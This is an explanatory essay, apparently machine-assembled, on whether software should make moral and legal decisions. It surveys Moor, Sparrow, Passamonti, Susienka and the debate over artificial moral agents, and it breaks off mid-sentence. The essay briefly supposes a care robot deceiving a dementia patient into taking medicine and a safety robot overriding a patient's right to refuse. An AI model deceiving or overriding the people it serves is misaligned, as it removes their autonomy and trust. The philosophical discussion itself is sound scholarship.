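# Should machines make moral and legal decisions? The arguments against it and the evidence from people who delegate to AI

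## What does it mean to say that a machine should not decide?

Machine decision-making is the use of software to settle questions that a person would otherwise settle, such as who receives a loan or whether a defendant is released before trial. Many of these questions are moral or legal, and philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have argued for decades over whether software should settle them at all. In 1979 the philosopher James Moor published an article titled *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* Much of the software now learns from examples, so nobody writes down the rule it follows, and some of it can produce fluent moral reasoning on request. Critics of machine decisions object to different things, and answering one objection can leave the others unanswered.

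### A wrong refusal

In an invented case, a public agency pays a benefit to people whose disability keeps them out of work. Under the test the legislature wrote, an applicant qualifies if she cannot work reliably. The agency buys a system from a software firm, which trains it on several years of past files to predict what the agency's staff would have decided about a new one. A woman with an illness that comes and goes applies. Her file records a number of good days, and the system refuses her. A caseworker with a long queue reads the one-line result and signs the letter. The refusal is wrong. Her bad weeks outnumber her good ones and no employer could count on her, so she meets the test.

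Government agencies already use software in decisions of this kind, though how much the software decides varies. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, in IBTimes UK, reports that the British benefits department is testing a model that only picks out claims for staff to review. Since 2020, the department has also used a tool that matches the illness a claimant enters to a central list. An official then reviews the case and makes the final decision. The tool's first version found the right match only 35 per cent of the time, and the current one is right 87 per cent of the time, according to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*.

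Australia went further with the tool that sets funding for older people's care. Human assessors collect the information and must then accept the tool's result, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee by Brennan, Sacher and Santow of the University of Technology Sydney. The submission reports 834 requests for review by March 2026. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support, according to iTnews in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

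### Four different complaints

Someone who hears about the refused applicant and says "a machine should not have decided that" may mean any of four things.

The complaint may be that a machine cannot make moral judgements. A moral judgement here means a decision about what ought to be done, made for reasons that the decider can understand and defend. The system found that her file statistically resembled others that ended in refusal. On this view, it did not judge her claim, and the same would be true if it had paid her.

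The complaint may instead be about responsibility. The applicant wants to know who wronged her, but the caseworker points to the system, the agency points to the firm, and the firm points to the agency's past files. Alrawashdeh (2023) argues in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* that computers might well make fewer mistakes than people, but that a person harmed by a machine has nobody to whom she can properly say "you have wronged me".

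Even a competent and answerable decider may lack the authority to decide for other people. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 magazine article, Moor notes that a robot may be perfectly competent to choose what someone eats next, but that person may still have good reason to want to choose for herself. But Moor thinks it could be wise to let a robot distribute aid in a situation like the one after Hurricane Katrina, when the human relief effort was, in his view, so incompetent that a robot might have been fairer.

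The last complaint is that handing decisions to machines makes people behave worse. The caseworker might have read the file if she alone had been responsible for the refusal. Perhaps the agency's director would never have told staff to turn away more sick people, but felt no discomfort approving a system with a stricter threshold.

In practice, these objections can apply separately. A minister who publicly takes the blame for every error does something about responsibility, but this doesn't improve the machine's capacity to judge. A machine that judged as well as the best caseworker in the country might still lack the standing to refuse anyone. Brennan and colleagues recommend that human officials should generally keep discretion, but they allow an exception where a machine uses it for the clear benefit of the person affected. That exception is hard to reconcile with an objection about capacity,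 since a machine that cannot judge also cannot judge in someone's favour. It makes sense if the worry is about power over vulnerable people and their means of redress.

The relevant evidence differs too. Capacity seems testable, and Moor proposes testing it by comparing a robot's decisions with people's or, better, by asking the robot for its justifications and assessing them. Such a test can establish that the justifications are good, but whether producing good justifications amounts to judging is settled by argument, if at all. Responsibility and authority also depend mainly on arguments about what blame requires and what makes power legitimate, although facts about who knew what are relevant.

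Surveys of public opinion cannot settle whether a machine is properly an agent. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews a large body of experiments on how people regard machines, and says outright that it has nothing to contribute to the philosophical debate on that question. That seems right, because people's fury at a self-driving car does not show that the car deserves it.

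Experimenters can directly test only the claim about effects, and they can't predict the results from the philosophy of mind. They can give some people a chance to cheat for money themselves, give others a chance to cheat through a machine, and count how often each group cheats.

### Four ways a machine can affect conduct

Behavioural scientists who study these effects distinguish four roles, taken from research on how people corrupt one another. A role model is someone whose conduct others take as a guide to their own. A machine can fill that role unnoticed, as when human traders see a manipulative strategy succeed in an online market and copy it, unaware that an algorithm is behind it. An advisor recommends a course of action, as a chatbot does when a teenager asks it what to do about a friend's secret. A partner takes part in the act, as a text generator does when a student uses it to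 write an essay and submits the result as original work. A delegate carries out a task for someone else, the principal. A shopkeeper who lets a pricing program set prices is a principal, and if the program colludes with those of rival shops, she can truthfully say that she asked only for profit.

Role models and advisors influence what people consider acceptable. Partners and delegates let people get what they want with less of the discomfort of seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest or unkind, and can do so without changing what people consider acceptable.

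One system can fill several roles at once. The benefit system is a delegate for the agency, an advisor for a caseworker who is free to disagree with it, and a role model for a trainee who learns from its output what a weak claim looks like. An experimental finding about one role does not necessarily apply to another. For example, how readily people follow a machine's advice is weak evidence of how an agency behaves once it delegates refusals to a machine.

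### What kind of machine is it?

Objections about a machine's capacity depend on what the machine can do, and Moor's typology is the usual starting point. He uses "agent" for anything that acts, including ordinary software, so the word does not imply blame.

Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into their design. One example is a cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right sum. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes them as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. Full ethical agents can do this too, and they have consciousness,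 free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human. Only full ethical agents clearly fit the ordinary idea of a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be fairly praised or blamed for what it does.

The benefit system is an ethical impact agent, since it leaves a sick woman without income. It is an implicit ethical agent only if someone built in a safeguard, such as a rule against refusing claims when medical evidence is missing. Bonnefon and colleagues use "implicit" more loosely, for any machine whose mistakes can do moral harm, so they would count the system as implicit even without a safeguard. It is not an explicit ethical agent, because it has only a score and a threshold, neither of which represents need or fairness.

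A language model that quotes the statute, weighs the good days against the bad and drafts a reasoned letter is harder to classify. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the same argument, allows for such cases. He says that an explicit ethical agent has general principles or at least behaves as if it had them, and that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. Much of the dispute about capacity is over whether behaving as if it had principles is enough. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, place present-day AI among the implicit and explicit agents and deny that it is a full ethical agent, because it lacks consciousness, intention and free will. Moor would agree that it is not a full ethical agent but think this beside the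 point. He holds that explicit ethical agents are the ones worth building, and that nobody needs to settle whether a machine could be a full ethical agent before asking whether one can decide well.

### What kind of decision is it?

Alrawashdeh distinguishes between original decisions, which require independent and often creative thinking, and derivative decisions, which implement original ones. A sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and the referee makes derivative decisions when applying them on the field. In Alrawashdeh's view, lawmakers likewise make original decisions and judges make derivative ones, though this is debatable where the law is vague.

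The distinction is meant to show who is responsible for a decision. In Alrawashdeh's example, a young woman comes to a hospital with chest pain. Under the hospital's guidelines, her age and sex make her a low risk, so a nurse puts her far down the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are at fault, not the nurse. Alrawashdeh concludes that computers should never make original decisions, but may make derivative ones if each can be traced to a person who is willing to take responsibility for it.

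Governments have drawn a similar line. When New Zealand's parliament passed a bill on automated welfare decisions in May 2026, the minister promised that machines would decide only straightforward cases that need no discretion (New Zealand Government, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026). In an example from Brennan and colleagues, the law grants a benefit to everyone whom a certain database lists as a citizen, so it makes no difference whether a clerk or a program looks up the name. The Australian disability bill they were criticising would openly cross the line by allowing computer programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a "state of mind". Taken literally, that last phrase implies that software can have something Moor attributes only to full ethical agents.

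On paper, refusing the disability benefit is a derivative decision, because the legislature wrote the test and the agency applied it. But Alrawashdeh admits that the line between original and derivative decisions is often blurry. To apply "cannot work reliably", for example, somebody has to decide how many good days are too many. In the hospital, a person wrote that kind of judgment into the guidelines, whereas in the benefit system it came from the training data. The derivative decision therefore includes a small original one that no one in particular made.

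The other difficulty is that responsibility passes back to the author of a rule only when the rule is applied correctly. The nurse applied the rule correctly, but the benefit system did not, because the applicant met the test. The legislature is therefore not to blame, but the agency, the firm or the caseworker might be.

### What it takes to be responsible

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains both. The control condition is, roughly, that she acted freely and could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition is that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might result from it.

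"Should have known" does a lot of the work. In the Encyclopedia's example John presses a button on a gym wall, starts the treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she breaks her arm. If he took the button for a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and that would normally excuse him. If there was a conspicuous warning sign above the button and he never bothered to read it, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and excuses little or nothing. For consequences, the usual standard is what a person could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not she actually foresaw it. (Philosophers call blame of this kind "derivative", because it derives from an earlier fault. The word has nothing to do with Alrawashdeh's derivative decisions.)

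Computers make both conditions harder to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes American judges who considered risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the program calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret.

Whether the caseworker is responsible depends on details that the signature on the letter does not reveal. If she works under a rule like the one for Australian aged-care assessors, she could not have changed the result, so she does not meet the control condition. If she works under the British arrangement, in which the department trains staff to check the tool's result rather than simply accept it, she had control. She did not know that the refusal was wrong, but she had the file and could have found out by reading it for ten minutes. Her case is then close to that of John and the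 warning sign. But if the agency allows her only four minutes per file, some of the fault lies with whoever set the quota.

The director never saw the application, but he chose the system and could have asked the firm how often the system goes wrong with illnesses that come and go. The firm's engineers controlled the design, but they may have had no way to foresee how the system would assess this file. In some versions of the story, nobody meets both conditions, and philosophers call that a responsibility gap.

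## Can a machine make a moral judgement?

The broadest complaint about the refused benefit claim is that a machine cannot make moral judgements at all. Some philosophers argue for this view from the nature of moral dilemmas and others from the nature of minds. One has tried to derive it from the mathematics of computation.

### The son and the app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a moral philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do whatever is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. He left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they do all they can, Zack will most likely live another ten years in poorer health. Adam is torn, so he installs an app that draws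 on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists and reproduces the advice of an expert panel very accurately. He does what it recommends and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow expects most readers to find this a caricature of moral thinking. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a reliable garage diagnose his car. Nobody would call either man shallow. If the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they chose sensibly given what they knew. Adam can't reassure himself this way, because any remorse he feels will be about what he did to his father, however good the app was.

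Sparrow takes much of this from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Applied to machines that decide for themselves, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and nobody can take it over from her in the way an accountant can take over a calculation.
2. A decision belongs to someone in this way only if it makes sense to imagine her feeling remorse about it.
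3. It makes sense to attribute remorse only to a being whose face, body and life among others allow people to tell real remorse from a show of it.
4. Machines have no such face, body or life.
5. So machines do not make moral decisions.

Sparrow also argues that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. A woman who once faced the same choice about her own father can tell Adam something that a glib stranger cannot, even if they use the same words. A machine has no such life to give its words weight. Sparrow adds that people could not tell a wise machine from a foolish one, and concludes that neither word applies to machines. At most, a machine can offer the kind of advice found in a book, such as an explanation of expected utility.

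The paper prompted at least one direct reply, *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023). The step about remorse and faces looks the most open to objection. A man whose face is paralysed by illness and who communicates by typing can plainly feel remorse, and his family will not doubt it. Sparrow could answer that they know him from a shared life. But then the face was never essential, and the question becomes whether a machine could share enough of people's lives for its remorse to be believable. Sparrow doubts it, though he admits that his doubt partly reflects the limits of his imagination.

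Authority explains why Adam might listen to one adviser more than another, but lacking it does not make an adviser wrong. An anonymous pamphlet against slavery could change a reader's mind by its reasons alone. Sparrow replies that such advice is all too often "motivationally inert", a psychological claim that experiments can test.

Sparrow's example also favours his conclusion. Adam is deciding about his own father, and it matters that he is the one deciding. But the benefit applicant doesn't want her claim to depend on the caseworker's character or life history. She wants the result that anyone would reach by applying the test properly. Someone could therefore accept everything Sparrow writes about Adam and still think a machine could judge her claim. Sparrow would probably answer that the agency's staff made the moral judgement when they chose to use the machine. He holds that designers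 and users do all the ethics involved in applying AI, and that they become responsible for what a machine does even in situations they could not anticipate.

### Reasons and feelings

A millionaire politician who gives alms for the sake of a photograph does the right thing for the wrong reason. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, use this example to ask whether a machine could ever act for the right reason. They think the distinction we draw in people, between complying with a principle and acting from it, does not apply to a machine that cannot depart from its algorithm. Such a machine can choose means, but someone else sets its goal.

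The argument from right reasons depends on two premises. The first is that judging morally means acting on the considerations that make an action right and treating them as reasons. The second is that a machine only computes what its program or training leads it to compute, even when the result matches what those considerations require. If both premises are true, a machine that always did the right thing would still never make a moral judgement.

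Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defended a view of this kind in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. They hold that moral judgement requires at least one of several capacities, and that machines cannot have any of them, even in principle. Their list, quoted in Susienka's 2026 article *Bearing the Moral Weight*, includes moral imagination, the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, and the ability to have moral experiences with a particular felt character. It also includes "wide reflective equilibrium", which means adjusting one's principles, one's verdicts on particular cases and one's other beliefs until they fit together.

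But some items on that list, such as felt experience, are harder for a machine than others. A language model can already write a passage that revises a principle in light of an awkward case, and readers can see that the revision is good without believing that the model is conscious. The claim that no machine could ever make a moral judgement therefore looks weak if judgement requires only adjusting principles and verdicts. If it requires felt experience, the claim depends on whether a machine could be conscious, and much of the discussion of reasons was really about consciousness.

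In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a being must be sentient (able to feel) to act for moral reasons. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but feels nothing. On her account, nothing matters to such a being. It can rank "avoid causing pain" above "save money", but neither outcome is good or bad from its point of view, so it has no values to act on.

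It is hard to say how much feeling would be enough. An obstetrician who has never been in labour can judge that a patient's pain justifies an injection, so a judge does not need to have had the exact experience at stake. Defenders of the argument can reply that she has felt other pains and knows from them what it is to hurt. That reply seems reasonable, but it only supports a claim about understanding, and leaves open whether a machine without feeling could reliably reach the right verdict about the injection.

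Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders reject the whole approach in their 2004 paper *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They count something as an agent if its behaviour, at a chosen level of description, is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, whether or not it has a mind. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan apply these three terms to moral machines, which take in information from their surroundings, make ethical judgements on their own, and act on those judgements in new and complex situations.

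The same system can pass at one level of description and fail at another. An applicant sees a form go in and a letter come out, so the benefit system seems to deal with each new case on its own. An engineer who sees the fixed numbers inside it may say it does not adapt. On Floridi and Sanders's approach, neither is mistaken as long as each says which level they are using.

Sison and Redín object that the three criteria come in degrees and do not explain what the word "moral" adds. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes partly meets them. Floridi and Sanders have good reason to treat machines as sources of moral good and harm, and their definition lets people discuss those harms without first settling what consciousness is. But if judging morally means understanding one's reasons as well as defending them, their definition does not show that a machine can do it. A machine can produce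 the arguments, but the two sides disagree about whether it understands them.

### The halting argument

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, tries to reach the sceptical conclusion without relying on consciousness. He starts from a result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. No program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run for ever.

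Suppose someone had written a checker that correctly predicts whether any program will finish or run for ever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction is "finishes", the program loops for ever, and if the prediction is "runs for ever", it stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. The problem of predicting whether a program will finish is called the halting problem.

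Passamonti then turns moral questions into a form that a computer could handle. Given an action *x*, the machine must determine whether *x* has a moral property *P*, such as being permissible, and *x* must also be consistent with all of the machine's earlier moral commitments, *C₁*, *C₂* and so on. He takes the demand for consistency from moral psychologists, who describe moral reasoning as checking a judgement against one's other commitments. His argument has four steps:

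1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, within the time available. A machine that fails to decide and just carries on with its previous action is not acting morally.
2. If a machine has learned its moral principles from examples, nobody can read those principles or work out how it will behave in unfamiliar cases.
3. Because of the halting problem, no separate "Moral Checking Machine" can determine in advance whether it will reach an answer or go on calculating for ever.
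4. So nobody can guarantee that it will always decide, and it is not a moral agent.

His example is a military drone with orders to destroy enemy aircraft on a base. The drone is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. After it decides to strike, civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields, and it must choose whether to strike or abort. If its calculation never ends, it will strike, because that was its last decision.

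Turing's result does not support the conclusion about the drone. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but programmers can, and often do, prove that a particular program finishes. An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so its engineers know how many calculations it will make before it starts. A language model repeats a similar process for each piece of text it produces, and its operators can cap the number of pieces. Engineers can know that such a network will stop even if nobody can read what it has learned. Passamonti's argument is about machines that learn from examples, and it is unusually easy to guarantee that many of these will stop. A system that searches without limit for a better option could run for ever, but so could one with hand-written rules.

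Engineers could also program the drone to abort if it has no answer after two seconds. Passamonti could object that a default is not a decision, and the objection has some merit, since the engineers chose to abort long before the civilians appeared. But a human pilot who follows standing orders to hold fire when in doubt also relies on a judgement that somebody else made earlier, and people still consider her a moral agent.

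In any case, the concern should be whether a program finishes in time, not whether it halts at all. A program that takes a year to finish does halt, but it's useless to a drone that has two seconds to decide. Passamonti cites Stenseke, who argues that the number of possible combinations makes moral problems mathematically intractable. That objection is more relevant because it concerns time, though people can't work through every combination either.

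It is also unclear why the argument would not exclude people. Passamonti asserts that a human operator would always decide on something, even if only to continue. But people freeze, and no device can certify in advance that a given officer won't. If a computer could in principle simulate the officer's brain, the halting problem applies to that simulation too. If no computer could, that has to be shown by an argument other than the halting problem. It is still reasonable to worry that a system trained on past examples may behave unpredictably in a situation unlike any of them. That is a good reason not to put it in charge of a drone, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could ever make a moral judgement.

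### Should anyone build moral machines?

Many writers set aside these questions about minds and ask whether there is any good reason to build "artificial moral agents". Most people who use the phrase mean less than it suggests. They usually have in mind machines that reason about moral questions without a person's input at the time, and many accept that such machines would not deserve blame. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), the philosophers of technology van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons researchers had offered and reject all of them. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

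Machine ethicists replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where the co-authors answer separately and do not always agree. Alan Winfield, for example, values the research as science but is sceptical about using such machines in the real world. Formosa and Ryan later wrote a longer defence.

**Inevitability.** Supporters argue that robots are entering hospitals, homes and armies, and will therefore need moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role, just as a therapy dog in a care home does not need to reason about ethics. Corti, which listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its results to a human operator who makes the decision. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build ethical software, reply in Poulsen and colleagues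 that they never thought machines should take over every such role. They want to keep people involved where, for example, the ethics is in dispute. They do consider it inevitable that people will build machines that act on their own in ways that matter morally. Formosa and Ryan add that a self-driving car has no time to consult anyone before an emergency stop. Sison and Redín point out that people still choose whether to put such cars on the road.

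**Preventing harm.** Guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors prevent harm without any moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that designers should aim for safety, and that calling a safe machine "moral" misleads the public. Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for a toaster. But they argue that it is not enough when a machine could rescue someone and does nothing, when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. For example, a robot designed only for safety might insist that a patient take her medicine, although she has a right to refuse it.

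**Complexity.** Designers cannot foresee everything a complicated robot will do, so supporters want it to have moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where the robot operates. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless because it can only play Go. Robbins later suggested separate zones for self-driving cars, with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this could lead to deaths if it left people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else, and that even inside the zone, one car could break down in front of another.

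**Trust and misuse.** Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then ask the public to trust them. Formosa and Ryan largely give up trust as a reason for building moral machines. They accept that moral reasoning could make a robot less trustworthy, for instance if it deceived a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car stops the engine from starting. They use the example to show how hard it is to say what counts as misuse. Formosa and Ryan ask whether the car would be any better if it could not consider her danger at all. That is a good question, but the problem in the example comes from a machine that already overrides its user, and an emergency button might solve it.

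**Understanding morality.** Some researchers hope that trying to program ethics will teach people about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Formosa and Ryan cite MedEthEx, a medical advice program by the Andersons, who claim to have generalised from expert judgements to a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Even if the claim is correct, it supports laboratory research but gives no reason to use the program in a hospital.

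On these points the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Neither wants ordinary appliances to make moral judgements. They disagree mainly about cases in which a safe design still leaves a moral choice and no person can make it in time. Such cases exist. Crashes in which a car must choose whom to hit leave no time to ask anyone, but they are presumably rare. Patients refuse medicine every day, but there is usually time to call a nurse.

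### Would machines be fairer?

The strongest argument for moral machines is that they could do better than people. They don't get tired, they can treat like cases alike, and they need not share people's loyalties and hatreds. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots, unlike some soldiers, would not rape or pillage.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that consistency is valuable only if the machine's moral principles are right, and people don't agree on what those are. They add that emotions may be necessary for good moral judgement, and that people may lose the skill of making moral decisions if they leave them to machines.

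Formosa and Ryan respond with the example of a car that must hit either a tree, killing its passenger, or a child. A human driver would act on instinct, while a machine may have time to take the moral considerations into account. They think it is better to consider them than not to, whatever the truth about morality is. Emotions can mislead people as well as guide them, and a machine might get the useful effects of guilt without feeling it. They also think it would be perverse to keep making worse decisions just to avoid losing skills, and people would still have plenty of moral choices to make in their own lives.

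This is persuasive about speed, but the case for consistency needs more support. If the benefit system miscounts good days, it will wrongly refuse every applicant whose illness comes and goes. A hundred caseworkers would make different mistakes, so some of these applicants would get their money. But a repeated error is easier to detect, and the agency could correct it for everyone at once. Whether consistency is an advantage or a danger therefore depends on whether somebody is checking the results.

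Freedom from bias is harder still, because people have to decide what counts as unbiased. In an example from Susienka, a bank uses a system to assess borrowers. The bank has chosen to put avoiding bad loans ahead of assessing everyone accurately, so the system turns away some people who would have repaid.

Trying to remove a bias also involves choices. In 2024 Google added hidden instructions to its Gemini image generator to make it show a wider range of people. When a user asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, the generator produced a racially diverse group. The aim was reasonable, but the generator applied it even where a person would have seen that it did not fit.

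None of this shows that people are fairer than machines. A machine can be more consistent than a tired official, and with enough testing it may be less biased. But if its fairness comes from choices that people made about data and errors, we can ask whether the judgement is the machine's or theirs.

### Whose judgement is it?

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, argues that moral judgement belongs to the people who designed and deployed the machine. He defines moral agency as a capacity for intentional action that rests on normative understanding and accountability. In his account, machines have only "delegated agency", which people authorise and limit for their own purposes. He draws on old stories such as those of Talos, the artificial guardian of Greek myth, and the Golem of Jewish folklore, a protector that people could deactivate.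 He sees a self-driving car's split-second choice as the result of trade-offs that people encoded beforehand.

Formosa and Ryan describe almost the same car, which counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because it was built to maximise total happiness. Unlike Radanliev, they call this an explicit utilitarian judgement, though a crude one. Radanliev seems to describe that car better, since its makers chose the principle and left it only the counting. His account is less convincing for the benefit system, where nobody chose how many good days were too many. People still decided to build and use that system, which is enough to support his claim about where responsibility belongs, but it does not follow that they made the judgement.

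His conclusion also depends largely on his definition. If moral agency requires intention and normative understanding, and machines lack both, then machines are not moral agents. Floridi and Sanders would reject the definition, and the history of Talos and the Golem doesn't show which definition is better.

Susienka's objection would apply even if the machine's answer were right. It concerns life-changing decisions in relationships that already carry duties, such as the one between doctor and patient. A patient denied life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for her in particular. Susienka calls this appreciation "bearing the moral weight". It is part of what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect that people owe one another simply as moral agents. A doctor who only passes on a machine's conclusion, without making it her own, withholds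 that respect.

Susienka also objects that a system working from large amounts of data does not judge a patient's own case and only describes people who resemble her in some respects. This seems less persuasive, because doctors also rely on what happened to similar patients, and it would be irresponsible of them not to. Susienka probably means that a doctor then decides whether the pattern fits the patient and takes responsibility for the answer. A hurried doctor may skip that step, in which case her argument would count against the doctor as well as the machine, but she could accept that.

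### Present machines and all machines

Some of these objections are provisional. In 2021 Sison and Redín objected that moral machines worked only in narrow domains such as chess, whereas a moral agent must be able to judge in every area of life. Language models now discuss moral problems from almost any area, so that objection is much weaker, even if their answers are poor. Sison and Redín's objection that machines do not choose their own goals is more durable, but they say they would readily recognise a machine with consciousness and free will as a moral agent. Radanliev likewise says that current systems lack consciousness and sentience, and treats a machine that had them as a different case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to stop sales of moral machines only until someone offers better reasons for making them.

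Whether the argument from sentience excludes all machines depends on what feeling requires. If only living organisms can feel, as some philosophers believe, the argument excludes every silicon machine. If feeling depends on how a system is organised, it excludes only machines without the right organisation, and there is no agreed test for identifying them. The argument from right reasons has the same uncertainty wherever it relies on felt experience, although Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mean theirs to hold in principle.

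Sparrow limits his claim to the foreseeable future, but he also writes that he struggles to imagine any machine capable of remorse. He suspects that if a machine shared people's lives so fully that they could not doubt its remorse, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine. That makes his conclusion very hard to refute, because any counterexample might not count as a machine. Passamonti means his argument to cover every computer that learns its morals from examples, including future ones, but it fails for present machines too.

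Susienka's argument depends least on what machines can do. She doubts that they will become able to bear moral weight, but adds that even if they did, people might still be wrong to hand over duties they owe one another. If a future machine were conscious, wise and sorry for its mistakes, the patient might still be entitled to hear the decision from her doctor.

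## Could a machine be a moral role model, and do people follow its moral advice?

People learn much of their morality by watching others. A new nurse who watches an older colleague speak to a confused patient, and starts to speak that way herself, has taken the colleague as a role model. A machine might influence people in this way even if it cannot make moral judgements. Experiments can test whether people take a machine as a guide, but whether they should is a philosophical question.

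### What people admire in a role model

In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski bases a moral theory on admiration for role models, whom she calls exemplars. In her view, people can identify admirable persons before they can define goodness, much as they could identify water before chemists found out what it was made of. They learn what goodness is by studying the people they still admire after reflection. Much of what they learn is about motives, because on her account a virtue includes a lasting disposition to be moved by certain things. Admiration also makes people want to resemble an exemplar, so they try to take on the exemplar's motives as well as actions.

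Zagzebski's theory is about people, but it implies an argument against machine role models. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, nobody notices, and she reports it even though she will lose a promotion for it. Her colleagues admire her because she cared more about the patient than about her record. Now suppose the hospital's software flags a dosing error of its own. The alert is just as useful to the patient, but the software had no promotion to lose and no wish to hide anything, so reporting the error took no sacrifice or effort. If a role model is someone whose motives deserve admiration, the software does not qualify, although its engineers might.

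Someone who thinks that machines could have motives will reject part of this argument, but even a machine with goals might have very little at stake when it does the right thing. Another problem remains under any theory of motives, because role models are partly evidence of what people like us can manage. An exhausted carer gets evidence that an exhausted person can be patient from her sister, who has sat up with the same father on other nights, but not from a chatbot that stays patient through the fortieth repetition of a question.

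The obvious reply is that people copy conduct without inspecting motives. Small children certainly do. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* describes how parents use rewards and sanctions to bring children into line with moral norms well before the children can grasp why those norms matter. Adults copy too. A driver who sees every other car slow down near a school will probably slow down before she knows why. If imitation works like this, a machine with no inner life could set an example as well as anyone.

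*Machine Ethics* argues, by contrast, that nobody can reach the rationality of ethical action simply by imitating others. The two positions are compatible, since one is about how moral learning starts and the other about what it has to become. A child who says "thank you" because she is copying a tablet or her mother has not understood gratitude. But if she asks why people say it, her mother, unlike the tablet, can answer from her own life, which gives some force to Sparrow's point about personal authority.

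A machine can also present a role model without being one. The Hastings Center's *What Does AI Jesus Teach Us?* describes an installation in a Swiss Catholic church where a hologram of Jesus, running on ChatGPT, answered visitors' questions in a confessional. This case is compatible with Zagzebski's theory, because a visitor who went home determined to be kinder presumably took Jesus as her model and used the hologram as she might use a sermon or a stained-glass window.

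The argument from motives therefore seems sound as an argument about who deserves imitation. It doesn't predict whom people will imitate.

### Do people conform to machines?

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many of his subjects gave the group's answer. Psychologists usually say that people conform because they want the group to accept them and because they suspect it knows something they don't. The first reason should matter little with machines, because few people worry about a computer's approval, but the second applies to any source that seems well informed, including a machine.

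Many conformity experiments have replaced the human actors with robots or computers. By 2021 the results were mixed, but on balance they suggested that adults do not conform to machines as they do to people. Children may be more open to influence. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues found this difference in an experiment with a group of robots, published as *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). But the experiments with adults tested judgments about things like the length of lines, and a person who trusts her own eyes over a robot's answer might be less sure of herself on a moral question.

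People do conform on moral questions, at least with human groups. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2013 experiment by Kundu and Cummins, who repeated Asch's procedure with moral dilemmas and found a strong effect, though with only 33 students. It also lists a German study in which people conformed less on moral norms than on social norms and norms of decency.

*Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) is one of the few studies to compare human and machine pressure on a moral question. Students first read 20 short descriptions at home and decided whether the person in each was mainly good or mainly bad. In one, a woman spanks her child with a spatula for getting bad grades, and in another, a woman gets a job only because her father is a friend of the boss. About two weeks later, each student answered again, after three others who always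 gave the opposite of that student's first answer.

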